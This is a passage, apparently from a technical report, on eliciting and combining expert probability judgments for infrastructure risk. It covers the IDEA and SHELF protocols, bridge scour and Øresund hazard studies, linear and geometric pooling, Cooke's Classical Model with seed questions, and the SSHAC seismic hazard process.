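The NRC recommends teaching experts about these biases before they see the evidence, because they may otherwise settle on a view from the first documents they read. It also recommends exercises on very low probabilities, which most engineers rarely have to state. This training can teach experts what a 95% quantile is and how to fill in the form. It also lets the team find confusing instructions before they affect the results.

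There is much less evidence that training makes experts better calibrated. Hanea and colleagues found some studies of undergraduates but no formal study showing that training and feedback work in structured elicitations. Practitioners disagree about which practice questions to use. Some ask about sport or the weather so that experts concentrate on expressing uncertainty. Others prefer questions from the experts' own field, which hold their interest but can start a long technical debate. Hanea and colleagues suggest using both.

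Practice is also of limited use for rare events, because experts get no outcomes to learn from. The Australian results don't show how much training helps, because the introductory meeting there covered the purpose of the exercise and the model's assumptions. The evidence that recruiting several experts protects against overconfidence is stronger than the evidence that training one expert does.

### One question from start to finish

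In the Australian study, the aircraft, given the cover name "Skua", was one Australia had never flown, so analysts built a model from another country's losses and asked experts how Australia's would differ. For example, if both countries flew the same number of Skuas for the same period and the foreign air force lost, say, ten because its crews lacked experience, how many would Australia lose, all else being equal?

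Experts had two and a half weeks to answer. They could read anything except the sources of the seed questions, and talk to anybody except other panel members about the exercise. The spreadsheet asked for four numbers in a fixed order:

1. The lowest plausible number of losses.
2. The highest plausible number.
3. The best estimate.
4. How confident the expert was, from 50% to 100%, that the range contained the truth.

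Suppose an expert gives a range of 4 to 16, a best estimate of 8 and a confidence of 60% that the range contains the true value. Other experts will have chosen different levels of confidence, so the analysts convert every range to 90%. Hemming and colleagues did this by multiplying each end's distance from the best estimate by 90/60, which turns 4 to 16 into 2 to 20. Assuming a bell curve would require a factor of about 1.95 and give roughly 0 to 24, so the simpler method may leave some overconfidence in place.

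Two days before the workshop, the experts received charts and tables comparing everyone's converted ranges. At the workshop, a facilitator went through the charts question by question and asked why the estimates differed, while a second facilitator wrote down the reasons. The experts came up with more than 200 factors that could raise or lower losses. One question turned out to have two equally valid meanings, so the team split it in two. Each expert then privately revised their four numbers or left them unchanged.

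This order is meant to limit anchoring. An expert who starts with a best estimate of 8 is likely to set bounds close to it, so all five protocols that Soares and colleagues compared ask for the bounds first. Asking for the confidence level last lets experts choose a range they can defend and then judge how confident they are in it, which is easier than finding a range that deserves exactly 90%. Earlier research cited by Hemming and colleagues found less overconfidence with this format than with fixed 90% ranges. Many practitioners also believe thinking about the bounds improves the best estimate. Hanea and colleagues call this sensible for one-off events but say researchers have not tested it enough.

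The question itself can also supply an anchor, as the ten foreign losses do here. Hemming and colleagues found that experts often answered in whole aircraft without noticing how large a percentage change each aircraft represented. After conversion to 90%, some ranges were so wide that they were of little use to the analysts. Participants suggested asking for the loss rate per 100,000 flying hours instead.

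Experts should also give their estimates soon after reviewing the evidence. NRC's project on human error covered 14 ways in which a control-room crew might fail, each with 8 to 25 combinations of conditions, and the experts could not keep all the data in mind. The team therefore reviewed the evidence for one type of failure, took a break, and collected estimates for that type before going on to the next. A rule of thumb for the workload is about 20 questions a day, but Hanea and colleagues know of no study that measured how the quality of judgments falls as the number of questions rises.

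### Whether discussion improved the forecasts

The Australian experts answered before and after the discussion, so Hemming and colleagues could compare their scores. Eight of the nine improved their hit rate, with their ranges typically containing two or three more of the 14 true values. Seven gave more accurate best estimates the second time, and the other two gave slightly less accurate ones. Most of the experts were still overconfident, and six still failed the study's statistical test of accuracy.

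The averaged ranges contained 13 of the 14 true values both before and after the discussion. The equal-weight average's combined score for accuracy and precision rose from 0.41 before the discussion to 0.49 after it. The experts' first answers, collected by email, had therefore already provided most of the benefit. When the analysts gave more weight to the experts who had done best on the seed questions, discussion lowered the scores.

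The study had no comparison group that revised its answers without discussion, so the improvement could have come from seeing the charts or from having more time. Clearer questions may also explain some of it. In the first round, ten seed questions asked for ratios, and some experts may have been unsure which quantity to divide by which. In the second round, the team had everyone answer in numbers of losses or similar counts. Apart from any effect on the scores, the discussion revealed the question with two meanings and produced a written record of the experts' reasons.

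### Interviews, Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Teams can organise private judgement and discussion in several ways. The table compares four of them.

| Method | What the experts do | Main cost | Risk that one voice dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual interview | Each estimates alone, in person or online, and analysts combine the answers | An interviewer's time with each expert | None, but nobody can correct a colleague's mistake |
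| Delphi | Each estimates alone over several rounds, and sees a summary of the group's answers after each round | Repeated contact, with the risk that people drop out | Low, though people may drift towards the group's figure |
| IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) | Each estimates alone, discusses the results, then estimates alone again, and analysts combine the second answers | One facilitated meeting, in person or remote | Moderate during the discussion, but the final answers are private |
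| Sheffield framework (SHELF) | Each estimates alone, then the group agrees on one distribution | An experienced facilitator, and usually everyone in one room | Highest, because the result depends on agreement |

The Delphi method has many versions. Soares and colleagues found that studies eliciting single values set the threshold for consensus anywhere from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids having to define consensus by running a fixed number of rounds and then averaging the experts' answers. The Australian study followed the IDEA protocol and added the seed questions. The NUREG-1150 experts did not share their estimates with one another, but under the NRC's current procedure experts defend their initial estimates in front of the panel and can then revise them.

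Critics of SHELF worry that a group may agree on a narrower range than its members believe. SHELF tries to prevent this by asking the group what a rational, impartial observer would conclude after hearing the discussion. The observer can spread probability over both sides of a dispute. This relies heavily on the facilitator, and Hanea and colleagues know of no study that has measured how much facilitators influence a group. They also found that experts using IDEA stay close to their first estimates unless they hear good reasons to move. This gives some protection against a forceful colleague but also preserves poor first estimates.

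Soares and colleagues suggest individual elicitation when a decision is urgent, and SHELF when so little is known that experts need to learn from one another. They advise against seeking consensus when the purpose is to decide what to research next, because the disagreement helps answer that question. These suggestions are based on reasoning, not tests. Hanea and colleagues found no experiment large enough to show which of the main protocols gives better estimates. The closest was a study with only three experts, in which the SHELF group's answer was better than each member's initial estimate.

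### Bridges that floods undermine

Scour is the erosion of the ground under a bridge's foundations by flowing water. Engineers attribute more than 100 bridge collapses on Britain's railways since 1843 to scour, and 15 people died in them. Engineers can predict how deep the scour will be at a particular bridge, but they find it much harder to say how likely a typical bridge is to fail in a flood of a given size. Lamb, Aspinall and colleagues gathered 19 experts in London in 2015 to estimate this likelihood (*Vulnerability of bridges to scour*, 2017). Twelve came from the UK, five from the United States, and one each from Canada and New Zealand. Nine worked in industry, five in universities and five in public agencies.

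The experts began by using paired comparisons to rank 20 factors that might make a bridge vulnerable. In each comparison, an expert saw two factors and said which mattered more. Twenty factors make 190 pairs, and the experts went through them twice, once for the piers in the river and once for the abutments at the ends of the bridge. Software then searched for a spread of scores for each factor that would reproduce the experts' choices. If 70% of them put foundation depth above bridge type, for example, a score drawn at random for foundation depth should be higher than one for bridge type about 70% of the time.

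For piers, a history of scour and nearby sand or gravel extraction both scored 0.71, an unstable river channel scored 0.68, and the type of bridge scored 0.18. The experts' scores for a single factor typically varied by about 0.25, so the ranking separates the top of the list from the bottom but not the leading factors from one another. Lamb and colleagues concluded that risk guidance could give more weight to changes in the river, such as dredging or removing a weir.

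The experts then gave 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the probability that a flood would cause a bridge to fail. They considered different foundations, rivers and levels of maintenance, and assumed British conditions. After much debate they defined failure as damage that threatens safety, disrupts service and needs repair, or damage that causes collapse or would if left unrepaired. For a flood of a size reached or exceeded about once in 25 years, the experts' combined central estimate was about 1% or less, with a range from about 0.01% to a few per cent.

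The central estimate of the probability that a 500-year flood would destroy or damage a bridge was below 20% for a well-maintained bridge on deep foundations in a stable channel, and nearer 50% for a poorly maintained bridge or one on weak foundations in an unstable channel. The experts thought the true probability could be anywhere from less than 1% to almost 95%. Since floods of at least this size occur about once in 500 years, the yearly chance that one destroys or damages a bridge could be anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 500.

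Better maintenance lowered the estimates, but by much less than the width of the ranges. The same experts had ranked a change in the inspection regime as the most important influence on how the risk might change over time. Lamb and colleagues noticed this tension. One possible reason is that some experts assumed engineers would inspect a bridge after every flood, while others did not. Some participants said afterwards that the questions should have given more context. For example, the questions did not specify whether a river was tidal or whether its bed was muddy or sandy.

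Climate change came near the bottom of the same list, with a score of 0.22. Some experts had considered its effects over the next few years and others over the long term. The Americans may also have worried less because their bridges typically have a margin of safety for a 500-year flood, whereas British engineers often don't know how deep an old bridge's foundations go. A planner who saw only the score could wrongly conclude that the panel thought climate change hardly matters to bridges.

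The experts also estimated how severe a flood should be before it triggers an inspection. Their median was a 26-year flood when the analysts weighted them equally, and a 5.6-year flood when the analysts weighted them by their answers to seed questions. An agency that followed the second figure would inspect its bridges nearly five times as often, although the experts' answers were the same.

### Ranking hazards around the Øresund

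Paired comparison can also help when a region has too many hazards to study each in detail. *Prioritization of hazards for risk and resilience management* applied it to the Øresund region, which has a bridge and tunnel between Copenhagen and Malmö, a major airport, ports and linked power systems. The study's eight participants had experience of risk there, half on the Danish side and half on the Swedish. None represented the infrastructure's owners or operators, so the paper presents its results only as a demonstration of the method.

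The researchers listed nine natural hazards and ten operational ones, drawn from past incidents, near misses and studies of similar infrastructure. The method calls for a workshop where participants revise the list, followed by a questionnaire that they complete alone. Participants compared every pair of hazards within each list three times, judging which was more likely to happen in the next five years, which was more likely to cause a disaster, and which was more likely to cause an emergency. Ioannou, in *Use of paired comparison to identify hazard scenarios*, defines an emergency as an event that severely disrupts the region's infrastructure but has a moderate effect on its cities. The questionnaire had 243 comparisons and took about 45 minutes, which leaves about 11 seconds for each.

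The researchers had no seed questions, but they could test whether each person's answers were consistent. If someone ranks a snowstorm above a storm surge, and a storm surge above an earthquake, they should not rank the earthquake above the snowstorm. Nine hazards form 84 groups of three, and a person who chose by tossing a coin would contradict themselves in about 21. All eight participants contradicted themselves far less often, which shows that their opinions were coherent but not that they were right.

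For natural hazards, the participants agreed enough to produce a group ranking. Very high winds, snowstorms and lightning that cuts the power ranked as the most likely to happen and among the most likely to cause a disaster. Storm surge ranked seventh for likelihood but near the top for disaster. For operational accidents, the participants agreed only on likelihood, and even there most of the scores were close together. Their rankings for disaster and emergency agreed no more than random answers would, although each participant's own ranking made sense. A risk matrix would have hidden this disagreement because it gives each hazard a single agreed position for likelihood and severity.

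In 2016, the participants ranked a pandemic among the least likely operational hazards but among the more serious. After COVID-19 spread in 2020, the researchers wrote that events had vindicated this judgement. However, a hazard the group had ranked as unlikely happened within the five years that the question covered. One event can't show that the ranking was wrong, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The ranking also contains no probabilities, so it doesn't show whether the participants thought the chance of a pandemic was one in ten or one in a thousand.

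## Combining the experts' answers

An event tree needs one probability or distribution at each branch, but a panel of experts supplies several. The rule for combining them can change the decision. In the bridge study, different rules led to two very different inspection thresholds.

### Two ways to average

Linear pooling is an arithmetic average. Expert i gives the probability pᵢ, the analysts give that expert a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1:

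p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Geometric pooling raises each probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, which amounts to averaging the logarithms:

p = p₁^w₁ × p₂^w₂ × … × pₙ^wₙ

With equal weights, every w is 1/n.

Suppose Expert A puts the yearly frequency of a failure at a plant at 1 in a million, Expert B at 1 in 100,000 and Expert C at 1 in 1,000, and the regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000. If the experts are weighted equally, linear pooling gives the arithmetic mean, about 3.4 in 10,000, which is more than three times the limit. Geometric pooling gives the cube root of the product of the three estimates, about 2.2 in 100,000, which is about a fifth of the limit.

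Expert C's answer makes up 99% of the sum behind the arithmetic mean. If Expert A lowered their estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would hardly move, while the geometric mean would fall to a tenth of its value. Raising or lowering any one answer by a factor of 1,000 changes the geometric mean by the same factor, whereas the arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answer.

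For larger probabilities, geometric means have to be rescaled so that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to 1. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, give the example of two experts who assign an event probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. The arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is about 0.1. The experts' probabilities that the event won't happen, 0.99 and 0.01, also have a geometric mean of about 0.1, so the two outcomes add up to only about 0.2. Rescaling gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. For failures as rare as those in the earlier example, the correction is negligible.

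### What each rule assumes

The arithmetic mean suits analysts who think one of the experts is right but cannot tell which. If A, B and C are equally likely to be right, the chance of a failure next year is the average of their figures, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that C is right. Failure-free operation can then reduce the weight given to C's figure. A thousand plant-years without a failure would have a probability of about 37% if C is right, and of at least 99% if A or B is. Reweighting the three experts by those probabilities lowers the average to 1.6 in 10,000. It would take nearly 1,600 failure-free plant-years to bring the average under the limit.

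The geometric mean is appropriate when analysts think all three experts are estimating the same quantity with errors that multiply, so that each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. Such errors tend to cancel on a logarithmic scale. However, the result is an estimate of the median, and the mean of a skewed distribution can be several times higher. A regulator needs the mean to estimate the expected number of failures in a fleet.

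Geometric pooling also has the advantage of giving the same result whether the experts update their distributions on new evidence before pooling or the analysts update the pool afterwards, provided everyone interprets the evidence in the same way. Linear pooling with fixed weights lacks this property. But if a single expert gives an outcome zero probability, the geometric pool does too, however likely the others think it is, which is a drawback in work meant to catch failures that most people overlook.

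Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, defended using the geometric mean to combine the estimates of an NRC panel on pipe breaks. The panel's results depended heavily on the pooling rule. In Brothers's example, five experts give estimates close to one in a million and a sixth gives one in 10,000. The arithmetic mean is 17.5 in a million, far from any expert's estimate, while the geometric mean is 2.25 in a million, close to the majority. If the sixth estimate is a hundred times lower than the rest, the arithmetic mean stays nearer the majority, but most of the outliers on the NRC panel were high. Brothers thought that one person should not control the group's answer, and that following the majority would avoid needless cost if the outlier was wrong.

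The cost argument also applies to underestimates. If the sixth expert has a one-in-six chance of being right, the geometric mean understates the expected frequency by a factor of nearly eight. Brothers also objected that linear pooling treats all the experts as equally knowledgeable about each question when some are not, but so does an equally weighted geometric mean. It only reduces the influence of experts who give high estimates, whether or not they know the subject best. Brothers accepted that the choice was a compromise and quoted the statistician Robert Winkler's opinion that searching for one objective rule is futile.

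With either average, agreement among experts does not strengthen the conclusion. Brothers takes an example from Winkler and the decision analyst Robert Clemen, in which the starting probability of rain is 50% and every forecaster says 55%. Any average gives 55%. But if the forecasters have independent evidence, two of them should raise the probability to 60%, and ten to nearly 90%. Infrastructure experts rarely have independent evidence because they read the same operating records and test reports, so their agreement should raise the probability much less.

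### Pooling distributions instead of best guesses

Most panels give quantiles, and the quickest way to combine them is to average the 5% figures, then the 50% figures, then the 95% figures. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call this a common and rather severe mistake. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging gives a range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps neither. Linear pooling of the full distributions spreads the probability over both ranges.

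The effect is just as large on the logarithmic scales common in risk work. Suppose two experts have medians of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and each is 90% sure of being within a factor of ten. Averaging the logarithms of their quantiles gives a 90% range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, as does geometric pooling of log-normal distributions. Linear pooling gives a range from about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁴, and the ratio of its upper to lower end is 36 times larger. The range is wider because linear pooling keeps the disagreement between the experts, which geometric pooling discards.

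Colson and Cooke report 2016 results from Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke on averaged quantiles in 33 studies. The averaged ranges failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 18 studies, including nine at the 0.1% level. Linear pooling, by contrast, tends to produce ranges that are too wide when the experts are each well calibrated but disagree.

Pooling experts' distributions works better than averaging their medians, even when only a single best estimate is needed. In 49 panels that Cooke and colleagues analysed, the average of the experts' medians typically missed the true value by 1.46 times as much as the median of their equally weighted pool. The mean error makes the difference look far larger because a few answers were wrong by many powers of ten. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, reports a mean error of 1,472 times the true value for averaged medians and 3.8 times for the median of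 the pool. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adds that recruiting more experts makes averaged point forecasts worse but improves the calibration of panels that give probabilities.

After the distributions are pooled, the plant in the first example may pass or fail its limit, depending on whether the limit applies to the median or the mean. If A, B and C each give a log-normal distribution around their figure, with a 90% range of a factor of ten either way, the linear pool has a median of about 1.2 in 100,000 and a mean of about 9 in 10,000. The plant passes on the median but fails badly on the mean, so the regulator has to specify which one applies before the panel meets.

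### Weighting experts by their answers to seed questions

Giving every expert equal weight leaves out any evidence that some judge uncertainty better than others. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the Classical Model in the late 1980s to use that evidence. The name refers to classical hypothesis testing, because the method treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and tests it against data. *SEJ applications* (2022), Cooke's list of studies and related papers, includes work on underground gas pipelines, Dutch dikes and erosion inside dams.

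The analysts begin by writing seed questions, which the experts answer in the same format as the real ones. Goossens and Cooke consider ten enough and want them to resemble the real questions as closely as possible. If the experts' field offers none, analysts can borrow from a neighbouring one. Taking several seed questions from one experiment is a poor choice because a single peculiarity of that experiment could make an expert wrong on all of them. General-knowledge questions are also unsuitable. In an early study by Cooke, experienced and inexperienced people did about equally well on them, but the experienced people did much better on questions from their own field. The almanac questions that NUREG-1150 used for practice would therefore have been a bad basis for weights.

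Each expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four bands. An expert who is well calibrated should find 5% of the true values below the 5% quantile, 45% between there and the median, 45% between the median and the 95% quantile, and 5% above it. The analysts compare these expected shares, p, with the observed shares, s, over N seed questions:

D = 2N × Σ s × ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would show a mismatch at least as large as D by chance. Analysts calculate it using a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bands.

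If an expert answers ten seed questions and 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true values fall in the four bands, the observed shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. Then D = 20 × (0.2 × ln 2 + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89, and the score is 0.83, the highest possible with ten questions. If the counts are 4, 1, 1 and 4, D is 27.3 and the score is about 5 in a million.

| True values in the four bands | Inside the 90% range | Calibration score | Likely fault |
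|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | None visible |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | None, or ranges slightly wide |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | Ranges possibly too narrow |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | Ranges too narrow |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 2 of 10 | 0.000005 | Ranges far too narrow |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | 10 of 10 | 0.001 | Median always too high |

The last row shows that wide ranges do not guarantee a good score. This expert's ranges contained every true value, but all ten were below the expert's medians.

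Scoring calibration alone would reward vague answers, so the model also measures how informative each answer is. For each question, the analysts take the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, and extend it by 10%. The information score is Σ p × ln(p/r), where p is the probability the expert gives to each band marked off by the expert's quantiles, and r is the share of the interval that the band covers, measured on a logarithmic scale if the quantity spans many powers of ten. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one whose range is half as wide, with quantiles of 40, 50 and 60, scores 1.15.

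An expert's unadjusted weight is their calibration score multiplied by their average information score on the seed questions. Calibration scores vary much more between experts than information scores do, so they largely determine the weights, and an expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving narrow ranges. In the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, the best-calibrated expert's calibration score was typically about 890,000 times that of the worst-calibrated expert.

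The model also gives no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. It needs this rule so that, over many questions, experts earn their highest expected score by stating what they really believe. The theory does not fix the cut-off's value, so the software tries different ones, scores each resulting pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off whose pool scores best. Sometimes this leaves only one expert with any weight. The analysts use the remaining weights, scaled to add up to 1, in a linear pool.

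Suppose A has the counts in the table's top row and an information score of 0.55. B has counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2, C has counts of 4, 1, 1 and 4, and both have information scores of 1.15. With a cut-off of 0.05, C gets no weight, A gets about 80% and B gets about 20%. The pooled failure frequency is 2.8 in a million, well below the limit of 1 in 10,000. If A and C exchanged their results on the ten seed questions, which are about something else, the frequency would be about 8 in 10,000, nearly 300 times as high.

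These are global weights, which are the same for every question. Practitioners more often use item weights, which depend on how informative the expert was on each question, so an expert who gives a wide range on an unfamiliar topic has less influence there. Some sponsors have preferred not to publish performance weights. Goossens and Cooke report that the US–European study of reactor accident consequences used only equal weights for its official output, even though the project also calculated item weights and found that they could give different results.

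### Do performance weights predict better?

By 2006, analysts had completed 45 Classical Model studies under contract, each with 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. Cooke and Louis Goossens published them in 2008 as the TU Delft expert judgment database and found that performance weights beat equal weights. Colson and Cooke later repeated the comparison on 33 studies done between 2006 and March 2015, most of them better funded and documented. Performance weights had the higher combined score (calibration multiplied by information) in 32 of the 33.

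Both comparisons are in-sample, meaning that the analysts used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. Clemen objected in 2008 that this shows little about how well the weights would do on new questions. The real questions can seldom provide that test, because their answers usually remain unknown. He therefore left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and checked how well the new pool predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in 9 of the 14 studies he tried. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about one time in five.

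Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In their example, two experts give a coin a 0.8 and a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so the pool gives heads the correct chance of 0.5. If one tail is left out, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the pool gives the missing tail a chance of only 0.32. When each toss is left out and predicted in this way, the likelihood of the ten results falls to about a hundredth of its original value.

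The bias in that example is real, but it arises because a single toss can change the weights by a factor of four. That sensitivity is itself a weakness of the method, and a fair test should reveal it. Tests that hold back several questions at once provide a better answer to Clemen. A team led by Justin Eggstaff tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies and found that performance weights did better in 45.

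Colson and Cooke preferred to use 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them. A study with ten seed questions has 45 such splits, and the analysts average the scores over all of them. Performance weights scored better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, and performance weights scored better in 42. If the methods were equally good, the chance of performance weights scoring better that often would be about 2 in 10 million.

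The size of the advantage varied widely across the 33 studies. In one, the performance-weighted pool scored 7.5 times as high as the equal-weight pool on the held-back questions, and in another it scored less than half as high. In-sample results can be misleading. In the study for Liander, a Dutch gas and electricity network company, item weights scored 0.51 in-sample and equal weights scored 0.11. On held-back questions, the performance-weighted pool scored about a fifth lower than the equal-weight pool, though Colson and Cooke tested only global weights on those questions.

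Performance weights beat equal weights in the 49-study comparison because they gave narrower ranges, not because they were better calibrated. On the held-back questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither score is bad. But a study with ten seed questions holds back only two, which makes it hard to detect ranges that are too narrow. The evidence supports the claim that performance weights give much narrower ranges with modestly worse calibration. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the decision. A dam owner ranking fifty repairs gains a lot from narrower ranges, while a regulator worried about the one plant whose risk is in the upper tail may prefer the wider ranges from equal weights.

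Cooke and colleagues used another test to check whether experts differ by more than luck. For each panel, they shuffled the answers to each seed question separately among imaginary experts, and repeated the whole process 1,000 times. If real experts differed only by luck, a real panel should look like a shuffled one. In 20 of the 49 panels, the average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the panel's shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such panels. They estimate that luck could account for the differences in about a fifth of panels. They also found that about three-quarters of the 530 experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level.

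Cooke co-wrote both later analyses, and one member of Eggstaff's team co-wrote the 49-study paper. The data are public, however, and others have used them. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in an analysis of 28 of the older studies, but no significant difference in a later analysis of 40. Colson and Cooke distrust those results because many of the figures differ from those the standard software produces.

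Newer work focuses less on the weights and more on the scoring. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, analysed 6,761 forecasts and found that performance varied more with the question than with the expert. They also found that weights based on the continuous ranked probability score could compete with the Classical Model. This score measures how far an expert's whole distribution lies from the true value, and it is more lenient towards experts who are consistently too high or too low. *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment* (2025) compared five scoring rules on the 49 studies and found that they responded differently to different biases, so an expert's weight depends partly on which score the analysts pick.

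### The case against weighting

Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argued that unequal weights are unlikely to bring significant benefits because a valid and reliable measure of expertise is so hard to build. For infrastructure, the most serious difficulty is choosing the seed questions. Analysts can score an engineer only on events that have happened or quantities that somebody has measured, such as last year's count of leaks or the strength of a test pipe. The risk assessment may depend instead on how often an undamaged pipe will break without warning, which requires extrapolating well beyond any data, and skill at estimating leak counts may not carry over to that task.

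Cooke replies that differences between experts persist from one seed question to the next, as the shuffling test shows, and that it would be odd to measure a large difference and then ignore it. But the test only compares seed questions with each other. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that if something peculiar to the seed questions caused the differences, the cross-validation results might not extend to the real questions. The argument is strongest where the seed questions resemble the real ones, as with pipeline corrosion rates measured elsewhere, and weakest for frequencies around one in a million a year.

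The number of seed questions is also small. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time will still capture at least eight of ten true values about 38% of the time. Ten questions can therefore identify a badly overconfident expert but will often miss a moderately overconfident one. The resulting weights can be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues looked at all 560 ways of holding back three questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one split, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0 to 100%.

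More seed questions would help, but experts tire, and those who already face dozens of real questions may resent the extra work. Colson and Cooke found no relationship between the number of seed questions and a study's performance in cross-validation. However, most of the studies they examined had between 8 and 16 seed questions, so their data provide little evidence about the effect of using thirty.

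The gains from performance weighting are modest by some measures. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the performance-weighted pool's and 1.46 times as large as the equal-weight pool's, so performance weights improved the best estimate by about 13% over equal weights. Most of the improvement over averaging medians came from pooling the experts' distributions, which needs no seed questions. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the method as fairly demanding, and Cooke and colleagues say the hardest part is finding analysts who can run it and explain it to the client. They add that much of the effort goes into writing clear questions, which any elicitation needs.

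Easier substitutes for seed questions have not worked well. Weights based on how often other scientists cite an expert did about as well as equal weights. In a few studies, experts rated one another, and those with the best ratings tended to do worse on the seed questions.

Performance weights help most when a panel includes a very good expert. In the 49 studies, their combined score on held-back questions was typically 2.1 times that of equal weights where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times in the rest. Colson and Cooke suggest running the cross-validation as part of each study and using equal weights if performance weights do better only in-sample. This rule is sensible if the analysts adopt it before seeing the results, so that they can't choose the weights that suit the client. They can also report the result under both sets of weights to show whether the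 choice affects the decision.

### Letting the experts agree instead

Some practitioners prefer to have the experts agree on one distribution through discussion, as in the Sheffield framework, instead of combining their answers with a formula. Discussion can reveal why C's answer is 1,000 times higher than A's, which a formula can't do. C may know of a corrosion problem that the others have never encountered, or may have misread the question, like the expert in NRC's human-error project who gave the wrong probability. The others should move towards C's answer if C knows of a real problem, and C should revise if it was a misreading, but any average, weighted or not, would fall between the correct answer and the mistaken one.

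Brothers thought that the pipe-break panel might have gained from more discussion aimed at consistency, and pointed out that critics of group discussion are inconsistent, because they worry that one or two forceful people will dominate a meeting but accept an arithmetic mean, which one or two outliers can dominate. Brothers also described an old philosophical dispute over what a pooled number represents. One side holds that only individuals have beliefs, so a group cannot have a probability. The other holds that a single person can be as divided as a committee and still have a probability, so a group can have one too. When a group agrees on a distribution, its members have at least accepted it, but an average of their separate answers is a figure that none of them holds.

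The evidence is less favorable to consensus. Simple mathematical rules seem to do better than both group interaction and elaborate statistical models, according to a review by Clemen and Winkler (1999) cited by Goossens and Cooke. A group usually does better than its average member but often worse than its best one. This evidence is decades old, and no large trial has tested the modern protocols, so it does not rule out using a well-run discussion.

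The two approaches are also easy to combine, as in the IDEA protocol. Discussion deals with errors that no formula can detect, and private final answers preserve any remaining disagreement. If the experts' answers still fall on both sides of the limit, some decision analysts recommend leaving them uncombined and showing how the decision changes with each expert's view. Earthquake specialists instead use the SSHAC process, in which evaluators build a distribution that represents the views of the whole technical community.

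## When experts hold rival models: earthquake hazard at nuclear sites

The SSHAC process takes its name from the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, which the NRC, the US Department of Energy and EPRI set up in 1993. In the 1980s, two large studies had estimated the earthquake hazard at the same nuclear sites in the eastern United States and reached different answers for reasons nobody could fully explain.

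A probabilistic seismic hazard analysis estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed a given level. Analysts need to know where earthquakes start, how often they happen, how large they are, and how strongly each would shake the site. For each source, they multiply the yearly number of earthquakes by the share that would shake the site harder than the given level, then add up the results for all sources. Repeating this for many levels gives a hazard curve, which might show that the ground's acceleration exceeds 0.2g, a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity, once in 10,000 years on average. East of the Rocky Mountains, large earthquakes are so rare that scientists don't understand their causes well, and specialists with the same records can defend quite different models.

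### Two studies of the same power plants

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one study for the NRC, covering all 69 eastern sites with operating plants. EPRI did the other for the industry and covered 56 of them. NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) describes how their methods differed. Livermore sent written questionnaires to 11 experts on earthquake sources and five on ground motion. It held no workshops and did not encourage the experts to discuss their answers. EPRI put its earthquake-source experts into six teams, each with a seismologist, a geologist and a geophysicist, gave them all the same database and held workshops. Its project staff handled ground motion themselves, using a weighted set of models.

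*Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, the committee's own report (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), describes the mean hazard curves as significantly different at most eastern sites and the medians as much closer. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts accounted for part of the difference in the means, giving estimates far outside the range of the other four. Because an arithmetic mean depends mostly on the highest answer, these estimates had a large effect on Livermore's mean hazard, which generally lay above the 85% quantile.

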